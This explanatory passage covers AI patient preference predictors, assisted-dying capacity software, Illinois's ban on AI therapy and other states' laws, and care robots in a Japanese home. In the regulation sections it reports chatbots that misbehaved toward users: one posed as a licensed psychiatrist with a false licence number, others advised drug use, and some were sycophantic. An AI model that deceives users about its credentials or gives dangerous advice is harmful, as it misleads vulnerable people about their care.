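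These percentages can mislead. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates guessed whether a patient would accept a clot-dissolving drug for stroke and were right 96 percent of the time. But 97.5 percent of the patients wanted the drug, so someone who always guessed "yes" would have been right more often than the surrogates. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa, (*o* − *e*)/(1 − *e*), where *o* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance, given how often patients and surrogates each say yes. Here *o* is 0.96 and *e* is about 0.95, which gives a kappa of 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

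Some errors come from surrogates projecting their own preferences onto the patient. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships to make end-of-life decisions for themselves and to predict their partner's. Participants tended to predict that their partner would choose much as they did.

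Other surrogates aren't trying to predict what the patient would want. One study found that 78 percent of surrogates gave more weight to the patient's well-being than to her preferences. HealthDay's *Surrogates Less Likely to Recommend Life-Sustaining Treatment for Patients With Dementia* (2026) describes a survey in which 5,965 people read about patients whose advance directive asked for life-sustaining treatment. Participants recommended it for 66.3 percent of the patients without dementia and 41.0 percent of those with dementia. A better prediction would do little for the patients who weren't recommended treatment, because their wishes were already in writing.

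### Predicting from people like the patient

The *patient preference predictor* dates back to 2007, and the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler set it out formally in 2014. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) explains the design. Researchers would survey a large sample of the public, recording each person's age, education, religion and similar traits, as well as their health, attitudes and relevant experiences. They would also ask what treatment each person would want in various imagined illnesses. A statistical model would learn which traits go with which choices. When a patient lost capacity, staff would enter her traits and medical situation, and the model would return a probability, such as a 70 percent chance that someone like her would refuse tube feeding.

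If 70 percent of people with a certain set of traits would refuse tube feeding, the model's best prediction for all of them is refusal, and it will be wrong about the other 30 percent. Adding traits makes the groups smaller, but the model still can't identify a woman who disagrees with everyone who resembles her on paper, as her daughter might.

Some critics object even to correct predictions made this way. They think respect for a patient requires a decision based on her own values, and that the habits of her demographic group are the wrong kind of evidence. In reply, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed a version that learns from the individual, which they call the P4. It would be a large language model adapted to one person, using some combination of:

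- her emails, blog posts and social media activity, her past treatment decisions, and transcripts of talks with her doctors if she agreed to recordings;
- her answers, given while she was well, to questions about treatment in imagined illnesses;
- her choices in experiments that make her trade one value against another, perhaps presented as a game on her phone;
- answers from relatives and friends about what she would want, probably collected after she lost capacity;
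- survey or health-record data from the wider population, as a base on which to build the personal model.

The adaptation relies on *fine-tuning*, in which developers continue training a language model on a smaller collection of text after it has already learned from a huge one. Earp and colleagues describe this as changing only the last few layers of the model's network, so that the model keeps its general command of language while its output moves closer to the patient's views. Developers can give some material, such as a medical questionnaire, more weight than other material, such as a shopping history, by training on it more often. The finished model would predict which treatment the patient would want, how she would want the decision made, including how much say her family should have, and how strongly she would feel about each.

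Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, two critics of the proposal, warn that a model like this might fall back on the views most common in its original training text. The family would find this hard to notice because the model would express those views in the patient's style. Earp and colleagues accept that this could happen but regard it as a technical problem that experiments can settle.

### What exists so far

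Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues acknowledge in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) that nobody has yet finished and formally tested the personalised predictor, though they are working on a prototype. Starke and colleagues built the first predictor to use machine learning, with data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of health and ageing. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes three versions. One used only demographic traits, another used information likely to be in a medical record, and the last added richer personal information. All three were better than the participants' partners at predicting whether a participant would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The highest average accuracy was 70.6 percent.

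Earp and colleagues call this a preliminary "P4-like" prototype, but it uses survey data and no language model, so it is closer to what Rid and Wendler proposed. The comparison with partners is fair because the prototype and the partners predicted the same people's answers. The 70.6 percent accuracy is harder to interpret without knowing what share of participants wanted resuscitation. If 70 percent did, a rule that always predicted "yes" would have been about as accurate.

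Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, is working towards testing such software on records from Harborview Medical Center in Seattle. *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live*, a 2025 feature from the technology site Ars Technica, describes the project as "in the conceptual phase". Ahmad's models use injury severity, medical history, earlier treatment choices and demographic details. He aims to predict patients' preferences correctly about two-thirds of the time, which would only match the accuracy of the relatives in the 2006 review.

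Ahmad can check a prediction only if the patient survives and can later say whether it was right. That leaves out the patients who die, who may well have wanted different things. Survivors may also approve of whatever kept them alive. According to PC Press' *Veštačka inteligencija na bolničkoj postelji*, a Serbian summary of the same feature, no hospital had introduced such a system and the project had not yet involved real patients.

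*Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations*, by Nolan, Balch and colleagues, used simulated critical care cases to study whether language models can take account of a patient's values when recommending treatment. The models had to apply values already written down, which is a different and easier task than working out values that nobody recorded.

### Fifteen people train an agent

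*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026) examines what people would be willing to hand over to AI. The researchers held four workshops in Singapore with 15 people aged 41 to 68, most of whom had a relative or friend with a life-limiting illness. Six participants couldn't name anyone they trusted to decide for them.

Each participant "trained" an AI agent by choosing the daily activities and goals of care that mattered most to them and rating how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then read five scenarios in which their heart might stop, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness with the family in dispute. For each, they decided for or against resuscitation, read the agent's recommendation and reasons, said whether they agreed, and gave feedback for the next round. The researchers simulated training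 by adding the participant's latest answers to the instructions for OpenAI's GPT-4o, without altering the model.

Sim and colleagues report that participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 decisions, or 86.7 percent. But in nine of those decisions, the participant agreed only after reading the agent's reasoning. The agent's recommendation matched the participant's initial choice in the other 56, about 75 percent of all decisions. Personal information also seems to have contributed little to these matches. A rule of resuscitating everyone in the first two scenarios and nobody in the last three would have matched 53 of the 75 choices, although picking that rule requires hindsight.

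Participants valued help working out what they wanted and putting it into words. Some also wanted the agent to defend their wishes when they no longer could. One woman said she would trust it over a doctor, and sometimes over relatives who "want you to live no matter what". Others would not delegate the decision. A man who had agreed with the agent in four of the five scenarios called life support "a very painful decision" that it could not make. Another trusted only his doctor. One woman trusted the agent because she had trained it, but still wanted a human to witness the process.

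Sim and colleagues favour a role between adviser and proxy, with the agent as an "advocate" that presents the patient's earlier reasoning to her family and doctors. They think this could be feasible in five to ten years. Giving the agent legal authority would be a much bigger change, particularly in Singapore, where doctors deciding about resuscitation don't have to follow even a human proxy's instructions. A sample of 15 mostly well-educated volunteers can show what views people hold about such agents, but not how common each view is.

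### How accurate a predictor needs to be

In 2024 Earp and colleagues argued that a predictor would be useful even if it were only somewhat more accurate than relatives, whose guesses they described as barely better than chance. That description understates the relatives' accuracy of 68 percent, which is well above chance on a yes-or-no question, though perhaps not far above guessing what most people want. Critics replied that a small gain wouldn't justify the cost, the loss of privacy or the power to challenge a family. Earp and colleagues now concede that their case is strongest if the predictor is much more accurate, but point out that modest gains would add up across the very large number of patients who lose capacity.

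An overall accuracy figure also counts all mistakes equally. Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, argues that wrongly predicting a wish not to be resuscitated is the worse error. The patient may die as a result, whereas doctors and family can reconsider treatment she turns out not to have wanted. If the fatal error is *k* times as bad as the other, withholding resuscitation makes sense only when the probability that she would refuse it is above *k*/(*k* + 1). For *k* = 4, that is 80 percent. A model that is right about 70 percent of the time may seldom justify that much confidence, so for many patients its output shouldn't change the default of treating.

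Accuracy can also differ between groups. In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders. A model trained on hospital records would learn this pattern, but Ahmad warns against forcing it to recommend such orders at equal rates. The difference may reflect mistrust of hospitals and poor communication, or it may reflect what patients want, and equal rates would override some patients' wishes. The surrogates in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* worried that predictors might be biased against minority groups, or that hospitals might use them to deny expensive care.

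### Changed wishes and missing reasons

Healthy people are poor judges of how they would feel about living with a serious disability. Rebecca Weintraub Brendel, who directs Harvard Medical School's Center for Bioethics, notes in the Harvard Gazette article *It's inoperable cancer. Should AI make call about what happens next?* that some people with devastating spinal injuries report a better quality of life a year later than before the injury. A system can present a patient's outdated values as current ones, which Ahmad calls the "frozen self" error. He proposes dating each statement and letting patients update their wishes.

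Earp and colleagues reply that a predictor could include data from the past few weeks, while an advance directive may be many years old and relatives rely on old memories. Recent data would help with opinions that drift over time, but not when the illness or injury itself would change the patient's mind, because a patient's emails from before an accident can't show how she would have adapted to life after it. Her family could learn more about that from a survey of people who have lived with the injury. But even if the software were perfect, this would be evidence about the person she might become, while substituted judgment, as usually understood, is based on the values she held when she could last decide.

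Another objection is that software can't appreciate the patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues think this objection holds software to a higher standard than relatives. If a son knows his father refused a ventilator, doctors act on that even when the son doesn't know why. They add that a language model could cite evidence, such as an email of sympathy to someone whose father had lost the ability to communicate because of a stroke, in which the patient wrote that he wouldn't want doctors to prolong his own life in that condition.

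The email is a good reason, but it can be found by searching, and once the family has read it, they can argue about what he meant without any prediction. If the model finds nothing so direct, it can still write a plausible explanation, and the family can't easily tell whether that explanation had anything to do with the prediction. The agent in Singapore could trace its reasons to preferences the participant had just entered, but a family would not be able to check the reasons of a model fine-tuned on twenty years of messages so easily.

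A patient may also have reasons that a medical prediction leaves out. One of the Singapore participants, a widow, chose resuscitation in most scenarios although she knew it seldom works. She wanted her children to know that they had tried. A model based on how much treatment she would want for her own sake would predict her choice incorrectly, because she made it for her children.

### Relief and pressure

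Deciding for a dying relative can be very distressing, and supporters of preference prediction hope that software would ease some of that distress. Earp and colleagues suggest that even a predictor no more accurate than the family could help, because the decision would no longer rest on the family alone. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* raises the possibility that a prediction would instead make the decision more vexing and emotionally complicated.

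The software's usefulness depends heavily on how often it and the family would disagree. Suppose a relative answers yes-or-no questions about the patient's wishes correctly 68 percent of the time, the software does so 70.6 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They would agree in about 57 percent of cases and be right in about 84 percent of those, which is useful reassurance. But in the other 43 percent, a family that has reached a painful conclusion would learn that the software predicts the opposite. In practice the errors probably overlap, which would make agreement more common but less informative.

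Families might also defer too readily to the software. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that language models can sound equally confident whether or not their answers are well grounded, and want a predictor to report its uncertainty. Emily Moin, an intensive care physician in Pennsylvania whose objections PC Press summarises, fears that families would trust the algorithm instead of talking to one another about what the patient wanted. The nine reversals in Singapore are a reason for concern, because those participants were judging their own wishes, which they knew better than anyone, and still moved towards the agent after reading its reasons. Some may have reconsidered for themselves, but a grieving son who was unsure what his father wanted would presumably be easier to sway.

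Patients and surrogates seem to want somewhat different things. In the interview study, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of a predictor, but a major theme was that surrogates should determine how decisions are made. The other five wouldn't use one because they decided by the patient's best interests. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8 percent of patients still gave priority to family involvement after learning how often surrogates are unaware of their preferences. Asking patients in advance whether they want a prediction, and how much it should count, would settle some of these conflicts.

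### Evidence, tie-breaker or decision-maker

A surrogate could weigh the prediction as evidence, along with the family's memories and the doctors' advice. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, one of the P4's proponents, told Kusterbeck that surrogates and doctors could give it some weight without following it blindly. This is the easiest role to defend, provided family members say what they think before seeing the output, as participants did in Singapore. The software should also show any statements by the patient that it relied on, so that the family can read them in context. Even then, the prediction could gain more influence than this role gives it. Bioethics Today warns that if such a predictor worked well, clinicians and surrogates might come to feel morally or even legally obliged to follow it.

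Earp and colleagues open their 2024 proposal with the case of a 26-year-old woman who has been in a vegetative state for six months. Her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. Under the same assumptions as before, when the software and a relative disagree, the software is right only 53 percent of the time. Using it to break the tie would therefore be little better than tossing a coin at today's accuracy, but the family would probably take the result far more seriously. The dispute could also affect the data, since someone has to choose which of her messages to include, and the husband and parents may remember different things. Ahmad would have people deliberate over contested recommendations, preferably with an ethics committee involved.

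Software that made the decision itself would be an autonomous system. Some ethicists have argued that predictors should replace relatives if they prove more accurate and less biased. The case for this is strongest when a patient has no family and no directive, and the decision would otherwise fall to a doctor who has never heard her speak. A prediction could help a great deal, but the doctor or an ethics committee could use it as evidence, so the lack of a relative is no reason to let the software decide. Someone would still have to answer for the decision. In *Putting AI to the Test*, researchers at the University of Miami Miller School of Medicine gave five chatbots three ethical scenarios, including one about a chatbot serving as surrogate, and judged them incapable of making ethical decisions independently.

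It is harder to refuse a patient who asks, while she is well, for the software to be used if she becomes unconscious, perhaps because she trusts no one else to respect her wishes. Her consent would answer the complaint that a machine had taken the decision from her, but it wouldn't make the prediction more accurate, so she would need to know how often such systems are wrong. A clearer option is for her to approve the answers in advance. Earp and colleagues report a suggestion that the software draft an advance directive for the patient to correct and sign. Relatives and doctors would then have her own decision to follow, at least in the situations it covers.

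### Software that judges capacity for assisted suicide

Preference predictors are meant for patients who can't speak for themselves. Philip Nitschke, the campaigner who designed the Sarco capsule for assisted suicide, has proposed a different kind of software, which would replace a psychiatrist's assessment of whether someone asking to die has decision-making capacity.

The capsule exists as a prototype, but a plan for assessment software doesn't show that the software would work. Jones describes the use of AI to evaluate eligibility for assisted dying as largely theoretical in *Why dying can't be left to machines alone*. A developer would at least have to compare the software's results with careful clinical assessments, and include people whose capacity is in doubt, to show that it works.

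The law is a more immediate obstacle. Jones writes that no jurisdiction allows autonomous AI to perform assisted dying. Where assisted dying is legal, such as in the Netherlands, Canada and parts of the United States, human clinicians must assess eligibility, obtain informed consent and remain responsible. A software verdict can't meet those requirements, and a doctor who signed one without examining the person would be reviewing an irreversible decision in name only. Jones is a theologian who supports assisted dying with safeguards, so he objects to the machine's authority, not to the practice.

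Brendel says that to have capacity, a patient has to grasp what a decision means emotionally as well as cognitively. Depression is common in some cancers, and she notes that people tend to change their minds about ending their lives once their symptoms are treated. A depressed man might explain his diagnosis and the finality of death well while his depression distorts how he weighs them. Brendel contrasts such patients with people who have lived for years with a disease like ALS, know they have reached their limit, and are neither depressed nor frightened. To tell them apart, an assessor may need to learn how the patient has changed, ask whether anyone is pressuring them, and see them again on another day. Brendel is doubtful about using language models for capacity decisions.

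Human assessors make mistakes too, and some may let their own views on assisted dying affect their judgement. Software might be more consistent, but it could repeatedly misjudge people whose depression doesn't show in their answers. Wrongly approving someone is also a much more serious error than wrongly refusing them, since a person who is refused can ask for another assessment. Software could still support the clinician by pointing out where a person seems to have misunderstood something, as long as it had no authority to certify capacity.

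## The Illinois law that keeps AI out of therapy

The Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act forbids therapists in Illinois from letting software counsel their clients. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 1 August 2025, and it took effect immediately. Both chambers had passed it unanimously, according to *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), a release from the Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR), which enforces the law.

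### How the Act divides the work

The Act's text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, sorts the work of therapy into three classes:

- *Administrative support* means scheduling and reminders, billing and insurance claims, and general messages about logistics that contain no therapeutic advice. Therapists may use AI for all of this.
- *Supplementary support* means other help that involves no therapeutic communication, such as keeping therapy notes, analysing anonymised data to track a client's progress, or finding outside services for her. Therapists may use AI here too, but they must review the data analysis, and they need the client's consent if the session is recorded or transcribed.
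- *Therapeutic communication* means any exchange in a clinical or professional setting that is intended to diagnose, treat or address someone's mental, emotional or behavioural problems. It includes offering reassurance or empathy to a person in distress. AI may not do this with clients directly.

Therapists remain fully responsible for whatever the AI produces. They may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, write recommendations or treatment plans without their review and approval, or detect emotions or mental states.

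The law also bars any person or company from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public in Illinois, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The department can impose a fine of up to $10,000 for each violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances, but it must hold a hearing first.

The Act's limits on using AI apply only to "licensed professionals". Its list of these includes psychologists, social workers, counsellors and psychiatric nurses, but its catch-all category excludes physicians, so the limits may not cover psychiatrists. This is odd, since a psychiatrist may provide the same talking therapy as a psychologist.

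### One therapist's day

Suppose a clinical social worker uses software to fill a cancelled slot and send reminders, which is lawful without anyone's consent. One client replies that she can't face leaving the house. Confirming the time of the client's appointment is still logistics, but if the software adds that it is sorry she is having such a hard week, it is arguably responding to distress with empathy, which only a person may do.

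A therapist who wants AI to transcribe a session must first tell the client in writing that she will use AI and for what purpose, and get written consent, which the client can later withdraw. Accepting general terms of use that mention AI doesn't count as consent. *Illinois Enacts Law Regulating AI with Sweeping Implications for Behavioral Health Delivery* (2025), from the law firm Orrick, at one point describes this consent as necessary for supplementary support in general. The Act's text is narrower, and a therapist who types her own notes and has AI tidy them up does not appear to need consent.

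After lunch the therapist asks the software to look for patterns in six months of notes. The Act allows this if the notes are anonymised and she reviews the result. It is less clear about identifiable notes, because it gives anonymised analysis only as an example of what it permits. What the software looks for also matters. Charting a client's questionnaire scores over time is tracking progress, but inferring from the client's words or voice that she is becoming depressed is detecting a mental state, which is unlawful even if the therapist reviews the result.

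The ban on detection may rule out a useful program, one that searches notes for signs of suicidal thinking and alerts the therapist. Such a program would work much like the mortality prompts in Pennsylvania's cancer clinics. Legislators were presumably worried about software that misreads faces or voices, but the Act doesn't distinguish between software that judges a client's expression on camera and a search that finds a worrying sentence in last month's notes.

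Next, the therapist has AI draft a treatment plan. She may use the draft if she reviews and approves it, but nominal review is most likely at this step. The Act doesn't define review or set any rule about time, record-keeping or independent assessment, so a therapist who skims a plan for ten seconds and signs it could claim to have complied.

At eleven that night, a client writes that she is panicking. Her therapist may not let a chatbot calm her down. Orrick thinks a therapist may send a message written by AI if she judges it appropriate and delivers it herself, so software could draft a reply for her to check. If the therapist is asleep, an automatic message could probably still give the client office hours and a crisis number. The client might get nothing else from her therapist until morning, though the Act doesn't stop her from using ChatGPT in the meantime.

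The main advantage of dividing tasks by statute is that a therapist can look up the rules for most of her work in advance. She can know that she needs consent to use a transcription program without knowing how accurate it is. The drawback is that the categories don't match risk very closely. The Act bans an automated sentence of sympathy but permits an AI-generated treatment plan that a therapist has approved, even though a bad plan approved in a hurry is probably more dangerous.

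### Chatbots that nobody sells as therapy

The Act defines therapy services broadly, as those provided to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health. A general-purpose chatbot that talks a user through a panic attack could seem to fit that definition. Its maker would argue that the product is a general assistant, not a mental health service, and that the user chose the topic. The law professor Sara Gerke also reads the Act narrowly in a University of Illinois interview, IGPA's *Q&A with Sara Gerke on Illinois being first state to ban AI*. She thinks it stops companies from marketing AI as a therapist but leaves patients free to use ChatGPT in much the same way.

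KESQ's *States are rushing to regulate AI chatbots* (2026), an article produced by the mental health chatbot company Wysa, cites a KFF finding that one in six US adults had used AI for advice about their mental health or emotional wellbeing in the past year. Among those aged 18 to 29, the share was 28 percent.

The Act also exempts three kinds of help, including self-help materials that are available to the public and don't purport to offer therapy. This should cover an app that teaches breathing exercises. It is less clear whether adding a disclaimer would make an app that holds long conversations about a user's divorce "self-help". The Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, asked Mario Treto Jr., who heads the department, about this. He declined to discuss specific examples and said he would look at "the letter of the law".

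The Act exempts religious counselling that is explicitly faith-based, provided by clergy or other religious leaders, and not presented as clinical care. A pastor who uses AI to help him answer a grieving parishioner therefore falls outside the Act. A chatbot that plays a pastor fits the definition less easily because it isn't a religious leader. A chatbot also can't qualify as peer support, which must come from people with lived experience of mental illness or recovery from substance use.

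### Finding violations

The department may investigate any suspected violation, but the Daily Herald reports that enforcement will be based on complaints. Complaints could work against an app that advertises itself as a therapist, since anyone can see the advertisement. They are much less likely to expose what happens inside a practice, because a client can't tell whether her therapist read the treatment plan before approving it, or whether software has been scoring her mood.

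The department appears not to have announced any fine or order under the Act by November 2026. This is weak evidence about compliance, because companies may have changed their products or left the state. Gerke says some apps seem to have withdrawn from Illinois already, though she doubts that a $10,000 maximum is enough to deter companies. The deterrent effect depends largely on what counts as one violation, which the Act doesn't define. A fine for each Illinois user would worry a large company far more than a single fine for running the service.

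Regulators can look for violations themselves, as Pennsylvania did. National Law Review's *‘Emilie’ Is Not a Psychiatrist* (2026) describes how a state investigator opened an account on Character.AI, a platform where people talk with invented characters, and searched for "psychiatry". He found "Emilie", described as a doctor of psychiatry, and told the chatbot that he felt sad, empty and tired. According to the state's complaint, it mentioned depression, offered to book an assessment, and gave an invalid Pennsylvania licence number.

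The State Board of Medicine sued the platform's operator on 1 May 2026 under the state's ordinary law against practising medicine without a licence. According to Mondaq's *Pennsylvania Sues Character.ai Over Chatbot That Posed As Licensed Psychiatrist*, the company argues that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer. That defence seems weak when a chatbot gives a licence number to a user who asks whether it is licensed. New York's Senate has passed a bill, S7263A, that would prevent operators from escaping liability merely by telling users they are talking to a machine. In the spring of 2026 the bill was awaiting action in the state Assembly.

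Investigators in Illinois could test public chatbots in the same way. They couldn't easily test a licensed therapist's private use of AI this way. They would probably need records of what the software produced and what the therapist changed, and the Act doesn't require therapists to keep them.

### What other states have done

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada, but these laws are less alike than the headline suggests. *AI In Psychotherapy* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Sheppard, shows that Nevada bars companies both from claiming that AI can provide psychotherapy and from making mental health chatbots available, while Tennessee bars only the claim. Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont follow Illinois in requiring that therapy come from a qualified professional.

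Utah permits mental health chatbots as long as they disclose that they are AI, but disclosure doesn't prevent bad advice. Nevada restricts therapists' own use of AI more than Illinois does, generally limiting it to administrative tasks.

California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, regulates how companies present AI. The state already barred unlicensed people from using titles and phrases that imply a health-care licence. AB 489 extends those bans to companies that develop or deploy AI, and covers their advertising and their systems' responses to users. Licensing boards can enforce it, and each use of a forbidden term counts as a separate violation. A chatbot like Emilie would very likely violate such a law. But the law has the same limit as the medical profession's policy against calling AI "doctor", since a company could drop the title and leave the rest of the conversation unchanged.

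California's legislature tried to go further in 2026 with SB 903, which would have banned companies from offering psychotherapy through chatbots and required clinicians to approve AI's therapeutic decisions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. One of his objections was that even routine screening results would have needed a clinician's direct approval. He invited a narrower version, and the bill's author has promised to reintroduce it.

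Colorado's law, HB 26-1195, took effect on 12 August 2026 and is probably the most carefully drafted of the group. Sheppard's *Colorado Joins Other State AI Leaders in Regulating the Use of AI* explains that the law lets AI take part in therapeutic communication when the therapist, client and software are interacting in real time. For example, a therapist could guide a client through an exercise with a chatbot and step in when it misunderstands the client. The law also exempts research under an ethics board and, with a clear disclosure, behavioural health technology that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised. Its advertising rule applies to everyone, but Sullivan (2026), in *Behavioral Health Law Ledger*, notes that violations may lead to discipline by licensing boards, which have power mainly over therapists.

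Other states regulate chatbots regardless of what their makers call them. KESQ reports that by 16 July 2026, 15 states had signed laws specific to chatbots, and one of the most common requirements was a procedure for detecting signs of self-harm and directing the user to crisis services. This requires much less than a ban on AI therapy, but it can cover the general-purpose chatbot that an Illinois client might use at night.

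All of these laws face federal pressure. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that aims to override state AI laws in favour of a national framework (Chatlani, *AI therapy chatbots draw new oversight as suicides raise alarm*). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, and states have kept legislating.

### Does the ban protect people who need therapy?

Illinois acted because of reports of harm. State representative Bob Morgan, who sponsored the Act, told Marketplace's *New Illinois law restricts the use of AI in psychotherapy* (2025) that social workers had brought him "story after story" of bad and sometimes dangerous advice. In one, a chatbot told a person with an addiction to take more drugs. The department's release cites a similar case from a news report, in which a chatbot recommended "a small hit of meth", but the recovering addict was fictional.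 Such cases show that a chatbot can give terrible advice, but not how often it does or how often people follow it.

The worst reported cases are the deaths of teenagers. Chatlani describes two boys, aged 14 and 16, who died by suicide after long involvement with chatbots and whose parents testified before the US Senate. These deaths are a strong reason to regulate chatbots but a weaker reason for the Illinois Act. The boys were using companion and general-purpose chatbots, not services sold as therapy, and the Act's ban is least certain to apply to such chatbots.

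Supporters also argue that therapy depends on a relationship between two people. In MindSite News' *AI Therapy for Mental Health Banned in Illinois*, the Chicago psychologist Linda Michaels said that a human therapist can "help and validate, and also question and challenge". Chatbots tend to be agreeable by design, which is dangerous for someone whose beliefs about himself are part of the illness. A man convinced that his family would be better off without him needs someone to dispute that belief. Developers might address this objection by training chatbots to disagree more, but that would not satisfy a client who wants a human listener.

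The Act is also meant to protect the jobs of behavioural health providers. The department's release lists this among the Act's benefits, and the state chapter of the National Association of Social Workers helped develop the Act. The safety concerns can still be sincere, but the aim of protecting jobs is a reason to ask whether the Act goes further than safety requires.

The strongest objection to the law is that many people who need a therapist can't get one. More than 100 million Americans live in areas the federal government classifies as short of mental health professionals. Someone on a six-month waiting list needs to know whether a chatbot is better than waiting.

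In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot their team at Dartmouth College built and trained on therapy conversations written by experts. They recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks, and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Among Therabot users, symptoms fell on average by 51 percent in those with depression and 31 percent in those with anxiety, and concerns about weight and body image fell by 19 percent in those at risk of an eating disorder. Users rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as patients typically rate one with a human therapist.

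The 51 percent figure overstates what Therabot did, because people on the waiting list also improved. Depression scores fell by 6.1 points among its users and 2.6 points among those waiting, so roughly two-fifths of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. The remaining benefit is still substantial. But the trial didn't compare Therabot with a therapist, so it can't show that the chatbot would adequately replace one.

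Staff monitored Therabot's conversations after each message went out. They stepped in 15 times because of concerns about a participant's safety, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate response, such as medical advice. The trial therefore supports using a chatbot that trained people watch closely, which is far more expensive than using a chatbot by itself. It provides no evidence for using an ordinary chatbot as a therapist.

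Illinois treats monitored and unmonitored chatbots alike, and in practice it may treat the better product more harshly. A company that built something like Therabot, tested it and honestly called it therapy would break the law, while a general chatbot that nobody had tested for this purpose could keep giving the same people advice. The label alone is a poor guide to which chatbot is safer, but there is a sensible reason to regulate it, since people who believe they are getting therapy may trust the advice more and stop looking for a clinician.

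In February 2026 Morgan himself introduced a bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB5003* (2026), to exempt supervised studies at academic medical centres. It would require safety testing, real-time monitoring for crises, and licensed professionals who could intervene. The bill's findings include that such research could expand access for underserved people. The exemption would expire in 2030, after the department had reported on the studies' results. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for HB 5003* (2026), a committee hearing set for 27 March was cancelled, and the bill went back to the Rules Committee that day.

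Even this exemption might not cover a trial like Dartmouth's, which tested a chatbot as a treatment on its own, because the bill would allow AI only as an addition to the services of licensed professionals. Researchers could then learn whether AI helps people who already have a therapist, but not whether it helps people who can't find one. Colorado's exception for FDA-authorised technology is a better model because it gives developers a standard of evidence they could meet.

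## Robots in bodily care and nursing

Care robots raise the question of how much of a patient's bodily care a machine should take over. *When Should We Use Care Robots?* (Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe, 2015) describes a care robot as a device that assists staff with patient care. Some lift patients or deliver medicines and linen, while others keep residents company. Many contain little AI, but a care home that buys one still has to decide which tasks to reserve for people.

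Japan has invested heavily in such machines for decades. About 30 percent of its people are over 65, and it has too few care workers, partly because the work is hard and pays badly. In 2013 the government began a four-year programme to develop robots for care, including machines for lifting, monitoring, toileting and bathing. The anthropologist James Wright studied the programme and then watched three robots at work in a care home. He describes his observations in *Robots Aren’t the Solution to Elder Care*, an interview on the podcast Tech Won't Save Us.

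### Three robots in one care home

The home, which Wright calls Sakura, had about 60 residents and 25 staff. The residents' average age was around 88, and most had dementia.

Hug is a heavy lift on wheels. A carer positions the resident over its arm, presses a button to raise her, wheels her to a chair or toilet, and presses another button to lower her. Carers at Sakura rejected Hug almost immediately, although they lifted residents by hand and more than 80 percent of them reported back pain. They said they wanted to care with their own hands and that using a machine was disrespectful to older people. In *Relatives and Robots*, Wright told Danely that one carer complained of moving residents "like a piece of luggage".

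Hug also took up time. Carers couldn't leave it in a corridor, where someone might trip over it, so they had to fetch it for each lift and put it away afterwards. A resident who can't stand needs about eight lifts a day. If fetching and returning Hug took two minutes each time, staff would spend two hours and forty minutes a day doing this for ten such residents.

Paro is a warm, furry robot shaped like a baby seal. It moves and cries when someone strokes it or calls its name. Staff and residents liked it at first. After a few days, one man kept trying to unzip its skin. A woman began taking it to her room and putting it to bed, often crying as she talked to it, and eventually refused to eat or sleep unless it was beside her. The carers decided to ration Paro and often put it out of reach.

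Pepper, a humanoid robot about four feet tall, was supposed to lead exercise sessions. Residents at the back could barely see or hear it, and few followed its instructions, so a carer had to stand next to it, copying its movements and repeating its words. Wright calls this deskilling, because the carer had previously used her skill to talk with residents and involve them.

Wright estimates that the robots took a few minutes of each hour away from care, which the staff noticed because they were already rushing. He traces the problem to engineers who saw care as a series of separate tasks, such as moving a body from bed to chair. In his three months with the engineers, he knew of only one visit they made to a care home. All three robots eventually left Sakura. The staff still accepted machines for chores that didn't involve touching or talking to a resident. The home already used tablets for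 its records and later adopted robot vacuum cleaners.

This evidence is detailed, but it comes from one home and depends heavily on the carers' judgement. In *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?*, a review of Wright's book, Hundt (2024) argues that Paro may have served residents better than the staff or Wright indicated. The woman's attachment to it could be a sign of distress, or of comfort she wasn't getting elsewhere. A couple of residents found Hug uncomfortable and others said it was fine, but the carers rejected it on everyone's behalf. Their idea of respectful lifting is partly local. In Britain, regulations from 1992 require employers to avoid manual lifting that risks injury, and nurses are expected to use hoists instead.

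### Later trials and wider use

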